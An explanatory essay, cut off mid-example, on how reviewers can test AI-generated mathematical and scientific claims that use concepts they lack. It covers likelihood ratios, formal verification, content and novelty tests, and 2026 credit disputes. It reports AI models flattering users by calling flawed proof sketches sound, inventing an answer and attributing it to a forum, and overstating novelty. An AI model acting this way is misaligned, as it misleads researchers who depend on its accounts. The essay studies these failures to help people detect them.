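# How to check a scientific claim made by an AI system when the reviewer lacks its concepts

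## The problem: judging a claim whose concepts the judge lacks

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs, scientific theories and experimental designs, and some of these rest on concepts their reviewers lack. A journal referee must then decide whether a result is sound, whether it is new and how far to rely on it, without the understanding a referee normally has. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how far one scientific community can understand another's theories, but the practical question of how to check such results is more recent. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a study of how far people can understand large language models, reports that automated proof search has settled several of Paul Erdős's open problems and dozens of conjectures from an online catalogue of integer sequences. It asks whether people will increasingly verify such results before they understand them. *Why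 and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) treats "verified" and "understood" as separate labels, and proposes that every paper on an AI-found result state whether any human can explain why the result holds.

### Time, training and concepts

Suppose a reviewer receives a two-hundred-page argument from an AI system. Page three introduces a term she has never seen, and every later page depends on it. She may just lack time, and could follow each step if she had a month. She may lack training, because the term is standard in a neighbouring field and a specialist there would understand it immediately. Or the argument may depend on an idea that no human yet has, in which case neither more time nor asking a colleague will help.

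A reviewer has a concept gap when she lacks an idea she needs to state or follow a claim. If the idea exists somewhere in human science, a colleague can explain it to her. The hard case is when no human has the idea, so she has nobody to ask.

People who lack training can still notice a great deal. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, the philosophers Duede and Friedman give the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who found the first pulsar in 1967 as a second-year doctoral student. She noticed a trace on the telescope's chart recorder that differed from everything else it had shown. She called it "scruff" and could not explain its significance. Antony Hewish and others then worked out that the source was a new kind of astrophysical object.

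A reviewer who cannot follow a claim cannot tell from that alone which of these shortages is the cause. The usual way to find out is to ask specialists, and so far that has often been enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, note that five mathematicians published a shortened, human-checked version on the same day and traced its crucial ideas to earlier human work. The new result therefore relied on existing concepts. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the more extreme possibility that some AI discoveries will rest on new mathematics that AI systems can pass to one another but cannot explain to people. That remains a conjecture, and the nearest documented cases are probably the chess concepts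 that researchers extracted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game.

### How foreign a theory can be

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, read Aristotle's physics as a graduate student in the 1940s. He lacked some of its concepts, and passages looked like nonsense to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn had been reading "motion" as change of place, whereas Aristotle's word also covered growth, alteration, and coming into being. Once he changed how he understood a few central terms, the text suddenly made sense.

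In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn called theories related in this way "incommensurable". Kuhn argued that the people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved were not simply mistaken, because a fixed position was part of what they meant by "earth". In Ptolemy's astronomy the sun was a planet, so "planets orbit the sun" made no sense. Kuhn called communication between people who hold such different theories "inevitably partial". In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he restated the claim he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had made that when meanings shift in this way, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

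Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that total failure of translation makes no sense. A conceptual scheme wholly foreign to ours would have to be largely true but untranslatable, and we cannot make sense of foreign sentences being true without translating them. So nobody could recognise it as a conceptual scheme. Davidson also pointed out that Kuhn was able to explain pre-revolutionary science in post-revolutionary English.

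When only some sentences fail to translate, the ones that do translate make the failures intelligible. In Davidson's example, a friend watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl" (the two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands). Either the friend has misjudged the boat or he uses the word differently, and a listener decides by considering how well the friend can see and what else he believes. Davidson argued that even partial failure doesn't prove a difference of concepts, because no evidence can force us to attribute the disagreement to concepts rather than beliefs. Kuhn later held that translation fails for small clusters of terms that define one another, and that the remedy is to learn the second vocabulary as a bilingual speaker does.

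A reviewer does not need to settle that dispute. On either account, she will realistically face a text she can mostly read, with a few terms she cannot understand. If no part of the text connected with anything known, she would have no reason to call it a theory. But Davidson's method is risky for her because it starts from charity, the assumption that a speaker is right about most things, and a charitable reader will read meaning into a text that has none.

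### Four things the text may be

The part of a claim that the reviewer cannot understand may be true and new, true but already known under other names, or meaningful but false. It may also have no content, in which case its sentences use the grammar and vocabulary of the field but imply nothing that anyone could check.

The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy had to consider all of these in 1913. On 16 January, Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras, sent him nine pages of mathematics. According to The Conversation's *The man who taught infinity*, two mathematicians Ramanujan had written to earlier had judged him a crank. MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, records that Hardy at first suspected a fraud.

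In lectures excerpted in IIT Kanpur's *Ramanujan*, Hardy later described how he sorted the formulas. He recognised one as Laplace's and another from a paper of 1907. He thought he could prove two integrals himself, and he did, with much more trouble than he expected. Others, in his words, "defeated me completely", and other mathematicians found the proofs only later. One formula was false, but it was among the most fruitful Ramanujan ever wrote down because it led the two men to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of the best work Ramanujan did in India was rediscovery.

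Hardy had two reasons to believe the formulas he could not check. He thought that nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false, and that the writer must be honest, because "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill". Both reasons rested on the formulas he had already recognised or proved. He wrote back on 8 February that it was "essential" for him to see proofs of some of the assertions.

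Hardy judged well, but this is one famous success, and the same correspondence also contained a false formula. He could not rely on Ramanujan's confidence either, because in a later letter, *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy*, Ramanujan defended a formula for the distribution of primes that Hardy had told him was wrong.

### How much a check is worth

Probability theory gives Hardy's reasons an exact form. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. With T for "true", F for "false" and E for the evidence:

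$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(F\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid F)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}$$

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 claims of a certain kind are true, so the prior probability is 1%. The text looks convincing for 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, which gives 90 true claims and 5,940 false ones with convincing text. A claim with convincing text therefore has a 90 in 6,030 chance of being true, or about 1.5%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from reading the text.

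If the reviewer replaces the impression with a check that 90% of true claims and 1% of false ones pass, 90 true claims and 99 false ones get through, and the probability that a passing claim is true rises to about 48%. True claims pass the check as often as they passed on impression, so the gain comes entirely from stopping more false claims. A second check with the same rates would raise the probability to about 99% if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but would add nothing if it passed exactly the same claims.

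Hardy's remark about imagination implies that false formulas would hardly ever look like these, which makes the bottom of the ratio small. His remark about humbugs concerns the prior. Either a great mathematician or a very skilled fraud could have written that letter, so he asked which kind of person is more common. Language models weaken both arguments because they can easily write false or empty mathematics in an expert's manner. Skilled humbug is therefore no longer rare, and an expert manner alone is poor evidence that the mathematics is sound.

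Real cases lack such tidy numbers. Kallel and El Louadi complain that when OpenAI released ten machine-checked results in August 2026, it did not disclose how many problems its model had attempted, so outsiders cannot compute a success rate. Kuhn had a deeper doubt about assigning probabilities to whole theories. The calculation seems to need a list of all rival theories or all possible tests, and scientists can only draw up such lists from inside one tradition. A reviewer who lacks the claim's concepts will have trouble thinking of the rivals. She can still use the ratio to compare one check with another, which is more modest and safer than computing a final probability.

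### What "verified" can mean

A high ratio is useful only if the reviewer knows what the check tested. Kallel and El Louadi distinguish three questions that people treat as one when they call a proof verified.

Derivational validity is whether the conclusion follows. In mathematics, software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can settle this. People or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof.

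Representational fidelity, or fidelity for short, is whether the formal statement means what people asked. For instance, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A formal development announced as a proof of it could define "even number" so that only 4, 6 and 8 qualify. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, since 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain open.

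The rest of a referee's traditional work is judging epistemic significance, meaning whether the result is new, whether it matters and whether its authors have framed it properly.

| Question | Who or what can answer it | Cost as claims multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow? | A machine | Falls towards zero |
| Does the statement mean what its authors announced? | An expert who knows the subject and the formal language | Roughly constant for each claim |
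| Is it new, and does it matter? | The research community | Rises |

A kernel check therefore rules out only one of the four possibilities, falsehood, and only for the formal statement. A renamed old theorem passes, and so does a theorem about objects that interest no one.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can settle fidelity. A program can compare one formal text with another, but the question that mathematicians asked is not a formal text, so somebody must judge whether the formal version matches it. This seems right about the final judgement, but it leaves open how much of the work before it software could do. Their evidence that the bottleneck matters is thin, as they admit, since it comes from two cases at one company. The unit distance result entered the literature within weeks, whereas one of the August results, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes, was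 still in dispute after four weeks despite its machine-checked proof.

### Why chess is a poor guide

In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), Carter, a computational biologist, observes that chess players trust the best engines because they are plainly stronger, even though people cannot fully understand their moves. He asks whether scientists will hand over authority to AI in the same way. His "legibility problem" is the risk that AI-generated scientific knowledge becomes incompatible with human understanding, either because its concepts do not map onto ours or because AI systems communicate it in forms that suit other AI systems. He distinguishes this problem, which concerns what AI systems produce, from the problem of seeing inside a neural network. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) also draws the parallel with chess and adds that scientists may be unable to tell when a theory they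 cannot follow will break down.

The comparison with chess fails on scoring. A chess engine and a beginner play by the same rules for a win, a loss or a draw, so a person who understands none of the engine's moves can still count its victories. Carter concedes that an engine cannot change how the pieces move, while a powerful scientific intelligence could change the concepts people use to describe the world. When concepts change, the standards for judging a theory can change too. Kuhn's example is Newton's dynamics, which many people rejected because it did not explain why bodies attract each other. Newton's opponents and followers disagreed about what a theory of motion had to explain, so counting successes could not have settled the matter.

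In his postscript to the same book, Kuhn maintained that an observer committed to neither theory could still usually tell the later one from the earlier by such things as the accuracy of its predictions and the number of problems it solved. Medicine relies on results in a similar way. Patients have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over seventy years, and its mechanism is still partly unknown. Carter uses the example to show that legibility comes in degrees, but it also counts against the strong form of his claim that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. Doctors could prescribe metformin once they understood the dose and the outcome, before they understood the mechanism. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* would likewise allow a treatment that works in clinical trials to be used before it is understood, if it is labelled "not yet understood". Such a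 trial is possible only because the claim has consequences that people can state in words they already have.

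## Testing whether an unfamiliar claim has content, and whether it is new

A reviewer who meets an unfamiliar theory first has to check whether any observation could contradict it, as a trial could have contradicted the claim about metformin. If none could, the theory has no content and later checks are not worth running. Otherwise, she still has to find out whether someone has already published the same idea under another name.

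### Why good writing is weak evidence

Editors and referees let empty text through long before language models existed. In 1996 the cultural-studies journal *Social Text* published an article by the physicist Alan Sokal arguing that quantum gravity had political implications. Sokal had deliberately filled it with nonsense about physics and mathematics, and he revealed the hoax after publication. *Social Text* did not use outside referees at the time, so the case is stronger evidence against its editors than against peer review.

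In 2005 three students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that generates computer-science papers by filling sentence templates at random. A conference accepted one of the papers, but without reviewing it. Better evidence that meaningless papers can pass as research came in 2014, when Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers that the computer scientist Cyril Labbé had found in their published proceedings.

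A careful reader would have noticed that the sentences in a SCIgen paper do not follow from one another, but language models removed that clue. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) cites an early measurement by Gao and colleagues, in which blinded reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones. Current models write better than that early ChatGPT. Even if the reviewers had recognised every genuine abstract, their verdict of "genuine" would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 3 (1 divided by 0.32). A detection program did much better than the reviewers, but it only shows whether a machine wrote a text, and a machine-written claim may well be true.

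Kamitani and Shirakawa trace the problem to the way people count coincidences. An observer who sees a convincing output thinks of all the outputs the system might have produced, and concludes that it could hardly have hit on this one by luck. But developers train these systems to write what people find plausible, so convincing outputs are common whether or not the claim is true. In the paper's running example, the observer imagines a million possible outputs, while the system in fact produces a convincing one 1 time in 50 when there is nothing to find. If genuine results look convincing 90% of the time, the observer believes the likelihood ratio is 900,000, and it is really 45. "Phantom evidence" is the logarithm of the overestimate, where N is the number of outputs the observer imagines and k is the effective number, here 50:

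$$\Delta=\log_{10}\frac{N}{k}=\log_{10}\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{50}\approx 4.3$$

Selection makes this worse. If someone runs the system twenty times and shows only the best result, the chance of at least one convincing output when there is nothing to find is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the ratio falls from 45 to 2.7. Rewriting the text or drawing better figures cannot restore the lost evidence, because neither adds information about the world. Praise from a second model doesn't help either, unless that model checks the claim against something outside the text.

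These numbers are illustrations, and the 1 in 50 is not a measurement of AI-written theories. Kamitani and Shirakawa also concede that they chose the definition of the effective number most favourable to their thesis. Their practical advice holds despite both caveats. They recommend measuring how often the same procedure gives a convincing result when the target is absent, as Francis Bacon demanded four centuries ago. A reviewer can do this by putting a decoy through the same tests as the claim. The decoy is a text of the same length and vocabulary about a concept invented to have no content.

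### Four tests for content

Suppose an AI system reports that alloys with high "lattice reluctance" (a term invented for this example) resist cracking, and gives a two-page definition of the term. A reviewer who cannot follow the definition can still run four tests using only words and measurements she already has.

#### Exclusion: what would the claim forbid?

Before anyone collects new data, the reviewer asks the system to list observations that would count against the claim. She crosses out any that existing theories also rule out, and asks a colleague who has not read the two pages whether the rest make sense. An acceptable observation would be an alloy with a reluctance above 5 cracking in fewer than 10,000 loading cycles.

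An empty claim can be recognised by how the system answers when asked what observation would count against it. The system may list only things that nobody expected to happen anyway, or describe them in more new terms, such as "a collapse of reluctance coherence". It may also name a proper observation but, once somebody makes it, reply that the alloy's reluctance was merely latent. One such reply can be fair, because every prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments and samples, any of which may be wrong, but if the system replies this way every time, the claim rules nothing out.

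In mathematics, the reviewer can ask for one object that satisfies the new definition and one that doesn't. If nothing satisfies it, every theorem about such objects is trivially true.

#### Use: can readers apply the definition alike?

Two readers see only the definition and do not talk to each other. They sort the same 50 unseen alloys into high and low reluctance, and they agree on 44. Some of that agreement is luck, so the reviewer computes kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

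$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the readers agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each reader calls half the alloys high, two people who guess will agree half the time. So

$$\kappa=\frac{0.88-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.76$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing gives. Two other readers then receive the decoy definition and agree on 27 of the 50, which gives (0.54 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.08. Guessers would agree on 25 on average, so 27 is unremarkable. The evidence is the gap between 0.76 and 0.08. If the decoy had also scored 0.7, the readers would probably have been sorting by some cue in the descriptions of the alloys, and the definition would deserve no credit.

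The labels need to be roughly balanced. If both readers call 90% of the alloys low, they will agree on 82% by chance, and the same 44 agreements give a kappa of only 0.33.

The new term fails the test if kappa is low. It can also fail when kappa is high, because both readers may have replaced it with an old term, such as hardness, without saying so. To check for this, the reviewer can ask a third reader to sort the alloys by hardness. If the piles match, "lattice reluctance" may just be another name for hardness. The readers should be people, or at least unrelated systems, since copies of one model may agree only because they share their training.

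#### Elimination: what is lost without the term?

To test a new term, the reviewer removes it and checks what is lost. "Prime" passes easily because without it mathematicians would have to write "whole number greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself" every time, and books on number theory would be much longer. If the reviewer can delete every sentence about lattice reluctance and the predictions still follow from the alloys' hardness, the term added nothing.

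Where there are data, she can measure the loss in bits. This is the idea of description length, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed in the 1970s: a concept is worth having if it shortens the total record, counting the length of the concept itself. Suppose 1,000 samples either cracked or did not, in about equal numbers. Recording the outcomes takes 1,000 bits, one for each yes or no. If the concept predicts 90% of them correctly, a colleague who knows the concept needs only the corrections, and Claude Shannon's formula gives their cost:

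$$1000\times\left(-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\right)\approx 469\ \text{bits}$$

The concept saves 531 bits, so it shortens the total description only if the reviewer can state it in fewer than 531 bits. Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, which makes 531 bits about a hundred words. A two-page definition would take perhaps 5,000 bits, and it would need nearly 10,000 samples to save that many. A definition that is too long to shorten the description of a small data set can therefore still shorten that of a larger one.

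The reviewer should compare the new concept with the best existing theory. If hardness alone predicts 80% of the outcomes, recording them takes only 722 bits, and the new concept saves 253 of those. The saving must also hold on samples the system had not seen when it framed the concept. A definition with enough exceptions can fit any thousand outcomes by listing them, but it will then predict the next thousand no better than a coin toss.

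#### Reversal: does the system defend the opposite equally well?

In a fresh session, the reviewer reverses the original claim, asserting that high lattice reluctance makes alloys crack sooner, and asks the AI to defend it. A colleague who does not know which version came first reads both defences. If she can't tell which has better support, the original defence is about as likely to appear whether the claim is true or false (a likelihood ratio of about 1), and the reviewer should ignore it. Typically the two texts will share definitions and a mechanism and differ only in the last step. If the original argument is sound, the reversed one should contradict a known measurement or contain a step the reviewer can identify as wrong.

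Real AI systems do reverse their answers. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies led by OpenAI researchers, describes how the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. It wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new session, he gave it an easier version first and then repeated the original question word for word, and it derived the three symmetries he had found in his own recent work. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reports in the same collection that when he offers a sketchy idea for a proof, models tend to answer that it works and write out details that prove flawed when checked.

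A good advocate can argue against a true claim, so a failed reversal test discredits the argument and leaves the claim itself undecided.

#### What the four tests miss

A concept can pass these tests and still be false. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance they called phlogiston. They agreed well enough on which materials, such as charcoal, were rich in it, and the idea explained both burning and rusting. It would have passed the use test and perhaps the elimination test. Even the exclusion test would have been slow to reveal the error, because when chemists found that metals gain weight as they burn, some replied that phlogiston had negative weight.

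A sound concept can also fail because its author explains it badly. Newton and Leibniz calculated with infinitely small quantities that neither could define coherently, and mathematicians supplied proper definitions only in the nineteenth century. So if readers score low on the use test, the reviewer should ask for twenty sorted examples and repeat the test before rejecting the concept. Passing is not evidence that a concept is new, since "prime" would pass all four tests and is more than two thousand years old.

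### When the answer is already in the literature

In October 2025 the OpenAI mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had dealt with ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems (eWeek, *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that contained the solutions, and "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of such a paper (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

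GPT-5's searches were still impressive, and they show why novelty is hard to check. Bubeck and colleagues describe Problem 515, which is about integrals along a path in the complex plane. The paper that solves it proves a more general result, stated in terms of subharmonic functions, and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. An ordinary search for the problem's own terms would probably have missed it. The solution to Problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and the main work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. A human reviewer who summarised the 1961 paper for a mathematical database overlooked the comment.

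Bloom, Terence Tao and others then began to post unsuccessful searches as well. Bubeck and colleagues call such a search a "soft certificate" that the literature contains no solution. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the search misses existing solutions. If it finds them 80% of the time, an unsuccessful search has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of novelty (1 divided by 0.2). If it finds only half of them, the ratio is 2.

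Google DeepMind ran the largest early trial in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Human graders could reach a firm verdict on 200 of its candidate answers, and 137 of those were wrong. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Among the remaining 13 solutions, 8 turned out to exist already and 5 seemed new.

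Feng and colleagues found the literature search harder than checking the mathematics. Their count of new solutions fell from 9 as they and outside experts located earlier work, and they describe their final classification as an upper bound on novelty. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports 4 new solutions and 9 old ones. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate and coauthor of the paper, had already run into this problem on Christmas morning 2025, when he posted what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user of the site pointed to a solution that Erdős had published in 1977.

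Human mathematicians rarely duplicate published results in this way. Feng and colleagues suggest that many of these problems were open because they were obscure, and that their solutions are so simple that nobody would have remarked on them if a person had found them. One answer was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, and another closely resembled a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Results on harder problems give this view some support. Bloom later picked 68 open problems for a benchmark, based on their interest and difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 3% on them with a budget of $300 per problem.

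A language model may also reproduce earlier work that it absorbed in training. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's logs to check that it had not simply copied the earlier solutions it duplicated, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed them in training. Bubeck and colleagues describe a case where this seems to have happened. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 how many parity checks a certain kind of error-correcting code on a network of n points must have. GPT-5 at first repeatedly answered roughly n, giving faulty arguments and an answer it had invented and attributed to an online forum. When challenged, it gave an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 (rounded down) are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then showed that this many are enough.

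Guruswami and Gopalan soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same result almost three years earlier, with exactly the same proof as GPT-5's. When they asked a fresh session whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. This query takes a minute, and a reviewer should run it in a session that has not seen the proof. It is only a partial safeguard, because Guruswami and Gopalan already knew about the paper when they asked, and nobody knows how often the same query fails.

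### How well software can check novelty

Many automated research systems generate ideas in bulk and use a program to discard those that someone has already published. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested how well such programs work. They took 95 machine-learning papers that appeared after March 2026, so that the papers would not be in the models' training data, and had a language model reword each one into four proposals that looked new. The mildest rewording changed only the voice. The most thorough used a different theoretical starting point and generalised the numbers. Each program then compared each of the 380 proposals with a pool of up to 20 papers, which included the original.

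A program that rejects everything would score perfectly on that task, so Liu and colleagues added two controls. In the first, they removed the original paper from the pool, so the same proposal now counted as new. In the second, they used 400 machine-generated ideas that were not in the pool and that researchers later published, at least in part. They counted any rejection of these ideas as a false alarm.

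They tested seven existing checks and one of their own, ClaimNov. ClaimNov splits a proposal into one to four claims and sorts them by type (problem, method, resource or result). For each claim, it finds the most similar earlier claims of the same type and rates from 1 to 5 how fully each covers the new one. A stronger language model then reads the ratings and gives a verdict on the whole proposal. The table shows ClaimNov and five of the existing checks.

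| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The filter by Si and colleagues rejected every disguised paper, but it is useless because it also rejected 96% of the ideas that researchers later published. Its rejections have a likelihood ratio of 1.04. ScholarEval rejected nothing at the threshold Liu and colleagues set for it. ClaimNov's rejections have a ratio of about 64 when compared with the later-published ideas, or about 20 when compared with the proposals whose originals were missing. A pass matters more to a reviewer who hopes to confirm novelty, and a pass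 from ClaimNov has a likelihood ratio of roughly 28 in favor of novelty. CoI-Agent does almost as well, and Liu and colleagues describe the two as statistically tied on this task.

Most good papers contain some established ideas, so a check that rejects any proposal containing one will reject far too many. When Liu and colleagues changed ClaimNov to reject a proposal if any central claim was already known, it caught all 380 disguises but also rejected 57% of the later-published ideas. In another test, they inserted one borrowed contribution into each of 100 new proposals. The normal version of ClaimNov passed 91 of them, and CoI-Agent passed 76, but ClaimNov named the source of the borrowed contribution in only 25 cases. It also did poorly on 160 real disputes in which a conference reviewer had pointed to earlier work. It ranked the reviewer's paper first 21% of the time, while choosing the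 paper whose text was most similar to the proposal was right 37% of the time. ClaimNov is therefore much better at judging whether a proposal as a whole is old than at identifying the earlier work it should have cited.

The detection rate would probably be lower than 97% in real use. The programs received a short list that contained the answer, whereas the hard part of Problem 515 was finding one paper among millions. All the material was English-language AI research, and the model that wrote the disguises also served as the judge. A reviewer of a result in group theory cannot assume the same rates apply.

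### Disputes over credit in 2026

Some AI results are new theorems but rest on other people's ideas, and critics have complained that the announcements hid this. After OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the mathematician Melanie Wood told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that very similar ideas were already in the literature and had not been credited. She added that it would be "professional malpractice" for a human who knew of those ideas not to credit them.

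The complaints grew sharper in August, when OpenAI published ten results from its Astra model. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports objections to two of them. One improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can pack in spaces with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depends on an argument from a paper he co-wrote in 2016, but presents it as original. He called this systematic and said it pointed to misconduct. The other shows that at least one group, in the algebraic sense, cannot be faithfully approximated in a particular way by simpler groups. Its key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, described that step as creative and elementary.

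OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians, and it promised small updates to the paper. It also reworded a press release in which it had claimed that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas and blamed the company's publicity. His explanation fits the group theory result better than deliberate plagiarism does. Either way, the press release was a poor guide to what was new. A reviewer would have learned more from a list of the closest known earlier work for each main step of a proof.

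The dispute in September was about where the ideas behind a result came from. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working privately on closely related equations. They had used several language models, including OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster said they had put all their drafts into Codex. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), he publicly questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work, and whether private Codex material had played a part. He also said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

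*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, and they had a new internal model work on all the open ones. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, and one group finished on 5 September. According to OpenAI, neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company recognised the pair's priority on the version of the related Euler problem in which an external force acts on the fluid, and said its own agents had solved the version without a force. It also said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

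A day later the company told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. This statement was stronger than the earlier one but narrower, since it covered only two months of prompts rather than anything derived from the pair's use of OpenAI's products.

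Buckmaster also alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because of his employer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit and apologised for one remark. The Next Web found no independent account of those private conversations.

Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by two people outside the dispute, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story. This part of the history is easy to trace in published papers.

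The private part is much harder to trace. If two proofs differ as much as OpenAI says these do, wholesale copying is unlikely, but a useful hint can be far shorter than a proof. From a rumour that somebody has solved a problem, a company with 10,000 agents can learn where to send them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its effort began with a rumour. An outsider would need the model's training data and the complete record of prompts to settle whether anything more passed between the two projects. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge the prompts, but people outside the company have only its word about the training data.

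## Results that can be checked without being understood

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole went to the blackboard at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and multiplied two numbers:

$$193{,}707{,}721\times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287=147{,}573{,}952{,}589{,}676{,}412{,}927$$

Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but his argument gave no factors, so a doubtful reader had to learn his theory and redo a long calculation. Frank Nelson Cole later found the factors, which reportedly took him three years of Sundays. Anyone who knows long multiplication can confirm in a quarter of an hour that their product is 2⁶⁷ − 1, without knowing how he found them.

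Cole's two factors are a certificate, which is something supplied with a result that lets anyone confirm it mechanically, without following how it was found. A reviewer who lacks the relevant concepts can use a certificate as well as an expert can. If the number were prime, no such pair of factors would exist, so she doesn't need to decide whether the discoverer is honest or whether the method makes sense.

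Some claims have no obvious certificate. If Cole had searched for three years and found no factors, that would not have shown that the number was prime. Primes do have short certificates, but these are quite different from a list of factors, and nobody knew that every prime has one until Vaughan Pratt proved it in 1975.

### Freivalds's test

When an AI system gives only an answer, a reviewer can sometimes check it with much less computation than it took to produce. Suppose the system reports that multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) A and B gives C. If the tables have n rows, the product has n² entries, and the ordinary method takes n multiplications for each entry. Recomputing the product of two 1,000 by 1,000 tables this way takes a billion multiplications.

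In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper check. The reviewer tosses a coin for each column to make a random list r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If AB = C, the two must agree. A small case shows what happens when C is wrong:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

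The last entry of C should be 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the test detects the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the test misses it. Two of the four possible lists expose the error.

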